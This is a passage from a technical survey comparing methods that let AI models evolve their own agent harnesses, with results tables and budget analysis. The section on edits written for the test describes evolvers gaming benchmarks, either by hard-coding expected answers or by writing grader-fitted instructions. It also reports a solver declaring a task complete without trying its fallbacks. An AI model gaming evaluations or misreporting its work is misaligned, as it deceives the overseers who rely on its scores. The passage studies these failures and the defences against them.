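With b_max = 4, b_min = 1 and 20 rounds, the formula gives 4 at the start, 2.5 halfway through and about 1 in the last round. Early candidates can therefore combine related edits, while the last ones each contain a single edit, whose effect is easier to measure.

Before any candidate runs, a critic (another call to the same model) reads the changed code and text and rejects benchmark-specific material. The evolver may name tasks when it explains an edit, but not in the edit itself. In the coding run, the critic examined 38 candidates and rejected only one outright, because the evolver had mislabelled the component it was changing. The run therefore provides little evidence of how well the critic detects memorised answers.

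The remaining candidates run on all the tasks used for evolution. To judge their scores, Xia and colleagues first ran the unchanged harness several times to see how far its own score varied. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 tasks run twice, this tolerance was 3 passes out of 178. A candidate then has to meet two conditions:

- Its score can't be more than the tolerance below the best score so far.
- Any extra tokens it uses must be worth the gain. On the coding tasks, a candidate that gains more than the tolerance may use 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each additional pass. A smaller gain earns no credit. The candidate must then save tokens, or add a kind of component that no accepted edit has used before, by enough to outweigh any extra cost.

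One candidate gained seven passes, which allowed it to use up to 10 + 7 × 25 = 185% more tokens, and it was eligible because it used only 130% more. In the first round, two candidates each told the agent to check its work before finishing and gave advice about slow jobs. RRSI accepted the one that gained 3.9 points. It rejected the other because its gain of 1.7 points was within the tolerance and it used 26% more tokens.

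#### Results

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the solver, RRSI raised scores on the tasks it evolved against by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 4.9 on engineering design and 1.1 on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal documents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 14.1 points. On five benchmarks not used in the evolution, the gains with Opus 4.8 ranged from 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified to 4.7 on JobBench, a set of professional tasks.

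Xia and colleagues also tried removing the limits on proposals, the limits on acceptance, or both. These runs used Harvey LAB for evolution, and the third column shows the average over three other benchmarks of office and professional work.

| Version | Harvey LAB tasks used for evolution | Other benchmarks | Million tokens per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
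| No limits | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| No limits on proposals | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| No limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The version evolved without limits did best on the tasks used to evolve it but gained almost nothing on other tasks. Anyone who looked only at the second column would have chosen the wrong harness. Xia and colleagues report that RRSI uses 30% fewer tokens than evolution without limits, although the figures in this table give 36%. RRSI's harness still uses 55% more tokens than the starting one, so some of its gain comes from extra computation.

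A second run of the whole search averaged 43.7 on the other benchmarks, compared with 43.6 in the first, so the result does not depend on one lucky search. Language models grade the office and professional tasks and might give higher scores to a certain style of answer, but simulations grade the engineering tasks. On Frontier-Eng, the engineering benchmark that RRSI had not evolved against, the score rose from 17.7 to 22.0 in both runs.

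RRSI accepted four of the 32 candidates it evaluated on Harvey LAB. One makes the agent recheck how completely it has covered the task, and the other three read the finished file and report what is missing. These checks would be useful for almost any written work.

### Edits written for the test

An evolver that knows the correct answers can write them into the prompt. Suppose the log reader failed a task to report the latency of the address `/checkout` on 3 March, and the expected answer was 412 milliseconds. The evolver could add the line "The latency of `/checkout` on 3 March was 412 ms." This edit passes the three weakest tests because it runs, fixes the failed task and breaks nothing, but the agent still can't read the new logs.

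A simple text search can catch the crudest cases. *Veritas* automatically rejects any edit that names a task or a benchmark. Another defence is to change details of the task, such as the date in the question or the numbers in the log. A working parser will give the new answer, while a memorised answer will now be wrong.

Edits can also fit a test without containing any answers. Xia and colleagues ran Meta-Harness on Harvey LAB and read the harness it produced. It contained 730 words of compulsory instructions, which began by stating that the agent would be graded against a strict list of criteria and that the grader would read only the finished file. The agent had to fill in a table with citations, the governing rule, severity, consequences and a recommended fix for each item. These instructions named no task, so a search for task names would have missed them.

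This harness scored 93.0 on the tasks used for evolution, the highest of the five methods compared. It scored 89.2 on Harvey LAB tasks that the evolver had never seen, the same as RRSI and 2.3 points above the starting harness. But it gained only 0.9 points on other benchmarks, while RRSI gained 3.9. Unseen tasks from the same benchmark share its grader and its type of document, so an edit fitted to either can still score well on them. To reject such edits, an acceptance test needs some tasks from another source, with a different grader.

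Once the system uses these tasks to choose edits, they are no longer held out, so the final score still needs a separate test set.

### Proving that an edit obeys rules

Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try. For some edits, a program can instead prove that a rule will hold in every situation. Wang and Akella (2026), in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, apply this idea in ext, a harness from the University of Texas at Austin. The design of ext is inspired by eBPF, a Linux feature that lets users run small programs inside the operating system's core. A faulty program there could crash the whole machine, so a verifier analyses each one before loading it and rejects any that it can't show to be safe.

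In ext, the agent writes policies that control its own execution, and a verifier must prove that each policy satisfies the specified rules before it loads. One policy decides when to compact the context, replacing a long conversation with a summary to make room. Coding agents such as Claude Code usually do this at a preset threshold, with a generic summarising prompt and a fixed level of reasoning effort. Wang and Akella argue that the agent often has more information about its current task than the developers who chose these settings, and could make better decisions while it works.

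Their demonstration limited Claude Opus 5.5 to 100,000 tokens of context and had it build a social-media server similar to Mastodon, once with Claude Code's normal compaction and once with the agent's own policy in ext. The timing of compaction decided whether the build finished. Claude Code ends a session if the context refills immediately after compaction three times in a row. Because each version ran only once, the demonstration shows that timing can matter, but not how often the agent's own policy would do better.

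The value of a proof depends on the rules. A rule for compaction might require that the user's original request always stay in the context. A policy could obey this rule and still discard the error message the agent needs next, so it would also have to pass a performance test. Proofs also work best for code with a precise specification. A verifier might prove that the log parser never opens a file outside the log folder, but nobody can prove in the same way that a new sentence in the prompt will make the solver more careful. A cautious verifier will also reject some harmless policies because it can't complete the proof.

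### When to remove old artifacts

A good edit can later become useless or harmful. A fact may expire, a better tool may replace an old one, or a new model may make a reminder unnecessary. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* lists prompt bloat among the recurring failures of self-improving harnesses. An evolver that adds skills without deleting any, as Recuris does, will tend to cause it.

Test-Time Harness Evolution (TTHE), another method in Xia and colleagues' comparison, produced a final harness with about 8,500 words of permanent instructions, which stayed in context after every compaction. About 1,000 of those words applied only when the agent had to produce a marked-up version of a source document. On benchmarks without such tasks, the agent still read these irrelevant instructions on every attempt, and its average score was 1.7 points below the starting harness's.

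RRSI's pruner looks for parts of the harness that have stopped producing gains. It records which kind of component each edit changed, such as memory or skills, and how the score changed. If no edit to that kind of component has raised the score in the last four rounds (five for engineering), the system tells the evolver to remove the unproductive material. By the published formula, this includes components that no candidate has changed during that time, so a useful memory edit from round 2 could be listed for removal by round 7 because no later edit changed the memory.

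The acceptance test partly protects against this mistake, because a harness with material removed has to pass like any other candidate. On the coding tasks, RRSI can accept a deletion that saves tokens even if the score doesn't rise, as long as the score stays within the tolerance. RRSI measures that tolerance from the best score so far, not the previous round's, so small losses can't add up unnoticed over many rounds. It rejected one edit to the coding harness that saved 13.6% of tokens but lowered the score by 2.8 points.

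Usage records, such as HarnessBank's activation signals, are a good way to find candidates for removal, but they are not enough to justify removing them. The log reader may need its parser for the old format only once a month, when somebody asks about earlier files. Deleting the parser would save a few tokens a day but cause a failure the next time it was needed. An engineer should therefore keep tests for rare but important jobs and archive deleted artifacts so they are easy to restore.

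A change of model is a good time to retest old edits. Luo and colleagues found that an edit that made Gemini 3 Flash reason more raised its Omni-MATH score by 15.3 points. When they added the same edit to the evolved harness of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already tended to reason for too long, the score fell by 15.7 points.

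## Choosing the editing model, the working model and the budget

A builder has to choose models for the solver and the evolver, which may be the same, and decide how much computation to use for editing. The evidence about the evolver looks contradictory. The A-Evolve paper found that larger evolvers produce better agents, while a later study that shares several of its authors found that the choice of evolver hardly matters.

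### The evolution-scaling hypothesis

Lin and colleagues, who built A-Evolve, propose that an agent's best reachable performance rises with the computation spent on editing it. Let F be an evolution strategy that starts from a given harness and ends with artifacts S_F, and let P(S_F) be the agent's performance with them. The environment and the solver's computation per task stay fixed. For an editing budget C, the best reachable performance is

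P\*(C) = max E[P(S_F)], over all strategies F that cost at most C.

The hypothesis is that P\*(C) strictly increases with the budget C. The budget covers analysis, tool calls, candidate edits and verification, and implicitly includes the evolver's capability.

By definition, a bigger budget can't lower the maximum, because any strategy that fits within C₁ also fits within C₂. Only the strict inequality is an empirical claim, and it is hard to test because an experiment tries one strategy while P\* is the maximum over all of them. An evolver may stop improving where a different one might have continued, or it may keep improving only because it is still approaching a maximum that has stopped rising. The inequality also has to fail once some strategy reaches a perfect score. An experiment can, however, test whether a particular evolver produces better harnesses with a bigger budget.

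Lin and colleagues ran two such tests on AppWorld, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the solver. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 edited the harness for 1 to 12 steps, reading ten attempts at each step. The score on the 50 test tasks rose throughout, with a substantial gain from the first step alone, while the score with Agent Workflow Memory soon levelled off. However, more steps also gave Sonnet more attempts to read, so the test doesn't separate the effect of more computation from that of more evidence.

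The second test compared Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as evolvers, and each larger model produced a better agent. Records from the Haiku and Sonnet runs show a possible reason. Haiku made 25 proposals, but only one tool passed verification, and eight failures each took three or more repair attempts. Sonnet made 21 proposals and added four tools, with two failures that it repaired. When the solver kept misidentifying the most-liked song, Haiku attributed the error to a wrong function call and tried to wrap every call in a new tool, which failed verification. Sonnet attributed it to the solver not working out what the question required, and added a check to run before submitting an answer.

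A larger budget doesn't always help. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), ten rounds of search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the solver on Terminal-Bench 2.1 found nothing better than the starting harness, Terminus 2. The best candidate tied with it at 70.8%, and the other nine scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. *Task-CoEvolve* attributes this to the model being strong enough to need little help. But the same model gained a good deal from Agentic Harness Engineering, which started from a much barer harness, so the starting harness probably matters too.

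### Seven evolvers compared

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, varied the two roles separately. For a solver f and an evolver e, let Δ(f, e) be the solver's score with that evolver's edits minus its score without any. They then defined two measures:

- *Harness-updating* is an evolver's average Δ over three solvers: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B.
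- *Harness-benefit* is a solver's highest Δ over three evolvers, which are the same three models.

The study tested seven evolvers and six solvers on SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (500 tasks that need several tools from 36 real servers) and SkillsBench (86 tasks in 11 fields). Every pair had the same instructions, starting harness, task order and editing budget. The table gives each evolver's average gain in percentage points.

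| Evolver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The best and worst evolvers differ by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the smallest model ranks first on SkillsBench. In one SkillsBench task, Opus 4.6 as the solver did not filter for finished jobs. Skills written by Qwen3.5-9B and by Opus 4.6 contained the same five steps, and either skill fixed the mistake.

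A gap of three points is small next to the differences between solvers, but not next to the gains. On MCP-Atlas, Opus's edits helped six times as much as Qwen3-235B's. The ranking on SkillsBench is also fragile, because Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Opus is only four solved tasks out of 258 across the three solvers. These results show that a small model can write useful skills, but they are too noisy to show that all seven evolvers are equally good.

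### Which solvers gain most

The next table shows each solver's harness-benefit in percentage points, with its score without edits in brackets.

| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (3.6%) | +1.0 (3.6%) | +5.8 (0.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (20.7%) | +4.3 (25.0%) | +1.1 (4.7%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (26.2%) | +7.0 (28.0%) | +7.0 (0.0%) |
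| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (66.0%) | +3.6 (42.4%) | +15.1 (5.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (73.2%) | +3.2 (54.0%) | +3.5 (24.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (74.2%) | +3.6 (61.0%) | +5.8 (25.6%) |

Lin, Wu and colleagues conclude that mid-tier solvers gain most. The pattern is clear on SWE-bench Verified, weaker on MCP-Atlas and irregular on SkillsBench. They suggest that strong models gain less because they already solve most tasks, but that can't explain the results on SkillsBench, where Opus failed about three quarters of the tasks. Taking the highest of the three evolvers' results also inflates every solver's gain. For example, Haiku's gain of 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified came from Sonnet's edits, while the other two evolvers' edits slightly lowered its score.

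Weak solvers had the most room to improve but often didn't use what the evolver wrote. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in only 25% of its attempts, GPT-OSS-120B in 45%, and Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B in about 96%. A language-model judge found that Opus followed the skills it loaded in 76% of attempts, Qwen3-235B in 35% and Qwen3-32B in 14%. Qwen3-32B's average adherence to its instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

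In one failed attempt, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the loading request in the same message as its analysis and plan. The environment accepts only one action per message, so the skill never loaded. In another, the skill listed fallback methods for turning text into speech. The first method failed, and the model declared the task complete without trying the others.

Lin, Wu and colleagues recommend training models to load skills and follow them. A simpler remedy for the first failure would be a few lines of control code that accept the combined message or load the skill automatically, much as Recuris does. The evolvers in this study weren't allowed to edit that code.

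A weaker solver can improve greatly with a harness built around its own failures. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a harness evolved with a Qwen model raised that model's average success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84.4% to 93.6%. But Qwen used the harness's recipe for domain calculations in only 31% of attempts, compared with 94% for Gemini.

### Why the two results differ

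The two studies let the evolver edit different things. A-Evolve's evolver writes tools, and the Haiku evolver's failures were mostly broken tools. In the later study, tools were read-only, and the evolver could edit only skills on SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, and skills, prompts and memory on MCP-Atlas. A 9-billion-parameter model may be able to describe a procedure in words but not write a reliable function.

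The benchmarks and solvers also differ. AppWorld tasks share many obstacles, such as the login procedure, so one good tool can help with most tasks. A-Evolve's scaling tests used only Haiku 4.5 as the solver. The later study left Haiku out of its comparison of seven evolvers but paired it with three elsewhere, and the stronger evolvers again did better on two benchmarks. Haiku scored 46.0% on MCP-Atlas with Opus's edits, 42.8% with Sonnet's and 41.0% with Qwen3-235B's. On SkillsBench, it scored 20.9%, 18.6% and 15.1%, respectively. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified did not follow this order.

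Finally, A-Evolve's developers tested the finished harness on separate tasks, while the later study scored each task as it came up, before the evolver had learned from it. The later study's method prevents a task's answer from leaking into its score, but the average includes early tasks that the solver attempted with almost no edits to the harness. Suppose one evolver's benefit grows evenly from 0 to 10 points over the stream of tasks and another's grows from 0 to 6. A test of the finished harnesses would show a gap of 4 points, but the average over the stream would show only 2.

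*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed two of these limits. It let each of nine evolvers rewrite all of the harness code for the same fixed solver, then tested the results on 448 unseen tasks. The gains ranged from 6.2 points for Gemma-4-31B to 16.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose harness scored 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a hand-built one. Almost all of the gain came from search tasks, and no evolver gained more than 3.3 points on office tasks.

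The choice of evolver clearly mattered here, but the benchmark probably exaggerates how much. Huang and colleagues kept only tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, and they judged this using harnesses written by four models, three of which then took the top three places. Even so, a spread of more than ten points supports the view that the evolver matters more when it is allowed to edit code as well as text.

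### Creating a harness and then improving it

*HarnessDev* (Wu, 2026) separates building a harness from improving one. In the creation stage, a model builds a complete harness from a minimal seed and a few example cases. In the evolution stage, it revises its own harness using feedback from the tasks. The creation results cover six models in four domains, with 2,207 test tasks from five benchmarks, and report both success and the tokens each harness uses.

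The generated harnesses were well behind mature hand-built ones for coding and for search and research, but matched or beat the chosen references for writing and machine-learning experiments. Token use varied widely. Revisions brought some further gains, but these were unstable, carried over only partly to unseen tasks, and depended strongly on which model ran the harness. This dependence on the model fits the solver results above and is a reason to retest any harness that was evolved with a different model.

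The evolver and the solver can also be the same model. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rewrote their own harness, starting from 49 lines of code, and the resulting harnesses performed about as well as Claude Code and Codex. Some benchmarks had few test tasks, so modest differences could have gone unnoticed.

### Editing the editing instructions

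Some of the budget can also go toward improving the evolver's own instructions. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps these instructions in five files, together called a meta-skill. The files cover how to diagnose a failure, when to borrow ideas from other lines of descent, how many new versions to try, what to propose, and how to apply the edit. The skill that the solver uses changes every round. Every second round, the same evolver reads a record of how well its recent edits worked and rewrites all five files.

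The system chooses which version to edit next by the highest value of

U + 0.5P + 0.25 / (1 + n),

where U is the version's validation score, P is the average improvement of its children, and n is how often the system has already chosen it. A mediocre version whose children keep improving can therefore beat a better one that has stalled.

Gemma-4 31B filled every role. The benchmarks were OfficeQA (questions about documents), SealQA (questions that need web search) and ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). The table shows accuracy on unseen tasks.

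| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 31.8% | 29.2% | 92.3% |
| Hand-written skill | 36.1% | 29.4% | 90.4% |
| Evolved skill, fixed editing instructions | 48.9% | 37.2% | 92.3% |
| Evolved skill and editing instructions | 55.3% | 45.3% | 94.2% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement between the third and fourth rows to the evolving instructions. But the version in the third row also tried only one edit per round and couldn't borrow from other lines of descent, so either restriction may explain part of the gap. A separate experiment gives another reason to doubt their explanation. The full system in the table ran for five rounds and rewrote its instructions twice. When it ran for six rounds with three rewrites, it scored 48.9% on OfficeQA, no better than with fixed instructions. With three rewrites spread over 24 rounds, it scored 39.8%.

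Wang and colleagues attribute the second drop to outdated instructions. Whatever the cause, running four times as many rounds made the agent worse. Evolving the skill clearly helped on the two question-answering benchmarks, but the evidence for also evolving the editing instructions is weak. Hyperagents likewise did not significantly beat a well-designed fixed procedure.

### Dividing the budget

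Lin, Wu and colleagues advise spending on the solver before the evolver. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6 started 36 points ahead of Qwen3-235B as a solver, while switching evolvers changed each solver's score by at most 5.9 points. But a more expensive solver adds to the cost of every task, while a more expensive evolver adds a single cost per run.

For an agent that will do many thousands of tasks, a stronger evolver can be worth buying even for a small gain, because its extra cost is paid once, while a stronger solver costs more on every task. In an invented example, the evolver processes 20 million tokens in a run, the solver uses 50,000 tokens per task, and a stronger model costs five times as much per token in either role. Upgrading the evolver then costs the equivalent of 80 million extra tokens, and upgrading the solver costs the equivalent of 200,000 extra per task. If the stronger evolver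 adds 1 point and the stronger solver adds 30, the evolver becomes the cheaper upgrade per point after 12,000 tasks. This calculation leaves out the solver's runs during evolution.

The choice of evolver should also depend on what it is allowed to edit. If it may write only skills, it makes sense to try a small model first. If it may write tools or control code, the evidence from A-Evolve and *Evo-Bench* favours a strong model. Before paying for either, a builder should check the solver's logs to see whether it loads and follows the skills it already has.

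A cheaper model may also make up for its weaker edits by trying more of them. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), which studied searches for better programs, found little difference between capable models when each used the same amount of computation.

Some search methods do best with a few long runs and others with many short ones. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared two methods on the same problem with about the same small budget, and one did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds, the other with 36 runs of 22 rounds. A builder who doesn't know which approach suits their system can start with a few short runs, which also show how much the results vary by luck.

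Testing every candidate thoroughly during the search can be wasteful. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) reports a search on the reading benchmark DROP in which 30% of the full evaluation budget gave the best average test score, and 20% did about as well. More evaluation during the search did not consistently help, but retesting the leading candidates at the end was worthwhile. The system should also save every version, because the evolvers in *Evo-Bench* often found a good harness early and then damaged it in later rounds.

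## Whether editing several parts beats editing one

A unified evolver can repair whichever part of the harness is at fault, but it also has more ways to go wrong. Some researchers have tested a single system by forbidding one kind of edit and running it again. Systems tested this way mostly did better when they could edit several parts. One large study instead ran several methods under the same conditions. It found that evolvers with nearly identical permissions produced very different agents, so a wide choice of edits is not enough.

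### Forbidding one kind of edit

Suppose a tool that reads figures from tables picks the wrong column whenever a header spans two columns. *SkillSmith* can fix the tool once, while a system that edits only skills has to write a correction into every skill that uses the tool. SkillSmith edits tools through four fixed operations: repairing a tool's code, changing its inputs and outputs, moving logic from skills into a tool, and moving logic from a tool into skills. When an edit changes how the solver calls a tool, SkillSmith also uses the same step to update every skill that relies on that tool.

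Moving logic into a tool also frees context for other skills. If k skills each contain the same ℓ tokens of instructions, and a tool replaces them with a call of c tokens and a shared description of d tokens, each skill shrinks by

ℓ − c − d/k tokens.

Suppose three of the log reader's skills each contain a 240-token explanation of where the latency field has moved. Replacing the explanations with one tool that has a 90-token description and a 20-token call saves 240 − 20 − 30 = 190 tokens per skill, since the description is shared among the three.

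With Qwen3.5-122B as both solver and evolver, SkillSmith scored 41.4% on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long tasks that combine several tools. When it could edit only skills, it scored 34.6%. A third version, which could edit tools freely but without the set operations or the matching updates to skills, scored 37.8%. Its tool error rate was 14.7%, compared with 3.2% for the full system. So about half of the benefit of editing tools depended on those operations and updates.

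The benefit was also greater with a larger model. On OfficeQA, SkillSmith beat EvoSkill, a method that edits only skills, by 1.5 points with a 9-billion-parameter model and by 10.2 points with a 397-billion-parameter one. The same model writes the edits and does the tasks, so the larger gain fits the evidence from *Evo-Bench* that editing code requires a capable evolver. Extra computation doesn't explain SkillSmith's lead, since with the 122-billion-parameter model it used 16.0 million tokens to EvoSkill's 18.4 million.

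*Space-X* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller test. Its agent answers questions about images, such as where a table is for someone standing by a chair and facing the door. The evolver can add tools, such as one that estimates depth. It can also change the "rules", which are the prompts, skills, memory and code that determine which tools the solver uses, how it interprets their results and when it answers. Zhang and colleagues let the evolver change only the tools, only the rules, or both, with the same development data and optimisation budget each time.

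On the ViewSpatial benchmark, new tools added 11.3 points, new rules added 4.7, and both together added 23.1, about 7 points more than the sum of the separate gains. One reason is that an agent can easily misinterpret a new tool's output. For example, a depth tool measures distance from the camera, and an agent that mistakes this for the distance between two objects will answer wrongly.

However, the joint version ended with 55 perception and geometry tools, while the tools-only version had 39, so the extra tools may explain some of the difference. In another of the paper's experiments, OpenAI's Codex harness had the same spatial tools as Space-X. Codex scored 70.3% on ViewSpatial, while Space-X scored 80.0% with fewer tool calls per question. The rules therefore seem to matter even when the tools are the same, although the two harnesses also differ in other ways.

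In *RemoteEvolver*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied what the agent lacked at the start. Their agent analyses satellite images. It can find specialised models on GitHub and Hugging Face, turn them into tools, and write skills based on successful runs. For example, when simple colour thresholds failed to trace a shrinking lake, the agent installed a model that outlines objects in satellite images.

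When Xu and colleagues withheld the specialised tools, tool edits raised accuracy by 27.1 points on Earth-Bench and 14.9 on OpenEarthAgent-Bench, while skill edits raised it by only 5.7 and 9.6. Skill edits added about as much when the agent had every tool from the start, at 5.7 and 10.6 points. Skills helped in both conditions but couldn't replace a missing image model.

The agent in *Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with only a web search tool, but it can write new tools, create specialised agents and store lessons. Without tool creation, its score on GAIA fell from 76.3% to 21.7%, while its score on the household tasks of ALFWorld barely changed. Without the lessons that guide its agents, its score fell by only 1.6 points on GAIA, but by 6.3 on ALFWorld and 9.9 on the travel-planning benchmark TravelPlanner. ALFWorld provides a fixed set of actions, so new tools add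 little, but lessons about how to use those actions can help.

The table compares the four systems. For Mem2Evolve, the starting score is that of a plain ReAct agent with the same model.

| System | Benchmark | Start | Without tool edits | Tool edits only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillSmith | WildClawBench | not given | 34.6% | not tested | 41.4% |
| SkillSmith | SealQA | 20.7% | 29.3% | not tested | 33.7% |
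| Space-X | ViewSpatial | 56.9% | 61.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% |
| Space-X | SPAR | 59.3% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Space-X | MMSI | 54.2% | 57.8% | 60.2% | 66.3% |
| RemoteEvolver, tools missing | Earth-Bench | 18.6% | 24.3% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| RemoteEvolver, tools missing | OpenEarthAgent-Bench | 11.7% | 21.3% | 26.6% | 30.9% |
| Mem2Evolve | GAIA | 18.5% | 21.7% | not tested | 76.3% |
| Mem2Evolve | ALFWorld | 86.9% | 94.1% | not tested | 94.3% |

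Editing both was best in every row, but the advantage varied widely. The most important edits supply something the task needs and the agent lacks. In one *SkillSmith* experiment, for example, the researchers replaced the code of three tools with empty stubs partway through a run. EvoSkill, which couldn't repair them, stayed at around 30% accuracy, while SkillSmith recovered to nearly 70%.

This also means the experimenters largely decide which part looks important by choosing what the agent starts with. Tools seem indispensable in Mem2Evolve because the agent starts with just one. If it could already open files and run code, its GAIA score would probably have dropped much less.

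An evolver that edits only one part can get much of the gain from editing several, if it edits the right one. In RemoteEvolver, tool edits alone achieved 95% of the full improvement on Earth-Bench and 78% on OpenEarthAgent-Bench. On Earth-Bench, adding skills to the new tools solved only one more task, assuming a test set of 70 tasks, which fits the percentages. In Space-X, tool edits alone achieved 42% to 49% of the full improvement. But a builder who restricts the evolver to one part has to know in advance which part to choose.

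### Four methods under the same conditions

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA. Every run used GPT-5.4 and lasted 20 rounds. Each started from either MiniSWE, a small coding agent whose source code the evolver could rewrite, or Codex, where the evolver could change only prompts, skills, settings and the code around the program. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2 and τ³-Banking, which has 97 customer-service tasks at a bank.

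Every starting and final harness attempted every task eight times. The table shows the change in average success rate, in percentage points, and the average cost of one evolution run.

| Method | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AHE | +5.4 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.1 | $1,135 |
| HyperAgents | +5.2 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.7 | $938 |
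| A-Evolve | −1.2 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 | $1,205 |
| GEPA | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.7 | −1.8 | $2,051 |

Each change has a standard error of about 1 to 2 points, estimated from how much scores varied across the eight attempts. Only five of the 16 changes exceed two standard errors: AHE's and HyperAgents' gains on banking, and AHE's gain on Terminal-Bench 2 with MiniSWE. Each figure also comes from a single evolution run, so a second run of the same method could give quite different results.

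The paper's appendix shows that all four methods could edit anything the harness allowed, so the table does not compare broad editing with prompt editing, even though GEPA began as a prompt optimiser. HyperAgents could also edit parts of its own search procedure. On Terminal-Bench 2, GEPA tried to improve the whole harness, and its final MiniSWE agent included new source code. Its focus was narrower only in the banking runs, where it concentrated on the prompt with MiniSWE and on the prompt and one skill with Codex. A-Evolve could edit as widely as GEPA but scored slightly lower in all four columns.

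The methods differ in how they diagnose failures and choose between versions. AHE writes a debugging report on each task, while HyperAgents lets the editing model browse the raw trajectories. A-Evolve uses a judge that sees the agent's behaviour but not its score. AHE and HyperAgents keep every version that runs properly and compare versions on 50 tasks. A-Evolve keeps a version only if it beats its parent on one attempt at each of about 20 validation tasks.

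That rule may have stopped A-Evolve too early. Its final agents came from rounds 1, 1, 4 and 2, while AHE's came from rounds 2, 15, 18 and 20. With so few validation tasks, one lucky early score could block better versions. Wang and colleagues retested four saved versions from A-Evolve's banking run with Codex and found that the best was from round 20, which the rule had rejected. They wrote their own implementation of A-Evolve, and the original did much better in its developers' AppWorld tests.

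### Do the edits work better together?

To find out which edits produced the gains, Wang and colleagues took parts of eight final agents and added each part separately to the starting harness. The table shows average success.

| Agent | Parts tested | Start | First part | Second part | All edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AHE, banking, MiniSWE | Display of tool results; written strategy | 27.4% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% |
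| HyperAgents, banking, MiniSWE | Direct access to banking tools; written strategy | 27.4% | 34.4% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| AHE, banking, Codex | Code that inserts advice; prompt and skills | 30.3% | 29.6% | 34.8% | 36.2% |
| HyperAgents, banking, Codex | Code that inserts advice; skills | 30.3% | 37.2% | 36.5% | 36.9% |
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | Instructions; code that checks work before submission | 65.9% | 67.7% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
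| GEPA, Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | Task advice; choice of command shell | 65.9% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | Prompt and skills; settings that preserve context | 69.9% | 70.2% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| HyperAgents, Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | Instructions; installation of checking software | 69.9% | 69.1% | 68.0% | 72.6% |

The full set of edits scored higher than either part alone in six of the eight cases, but this is limited evidence for joint editing. On Terminal-Bench 2, the two parts contained only some of the final agent's edits, so the full set may have won because of edits that were in neither part. On banking, where the two parts together made up the whole agent, the full set won in only two of four cases. Most of the differences between the full set and the better part are also smaller than two points.

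For AHE's two banking agents, written guidance alone produced most of the gain. But the evolver could edit everything when it wrote that guidance, so this result doesn't show what an evolver that could edit only text would have written.

The effect of combining two parts has a simple measure. Let S₀ be the starting score, S_A and S_B the scores with one part each, and S_AB the score with both. The interaction is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains:

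I = (S_AB − S₀) − (S_A − S₀) − (S_B − S₀)

A positive value means the parts help each other, and a negative one means they overlap or interfere. The next table adds the same calculation for Space-X and RemoteEvolver, where the researchers restricted the evolver from the start instead of taking a finished agent apart.

| System and benchmark | Interaction, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Space-X, ViewSpatial | +7.2 |
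| Space-X, SPAR | +4.7 |
| Space-X, MMSI | +2.5 |
| AHE, banking, Codex | +2.1 |
| AHE, banking, MiniSWE | 0.0 |
| RemoteEvolver, Earth-Bench | −4.3 |
| RemoteEvolver, OpenEarthAgent-Bench | −5.3 |
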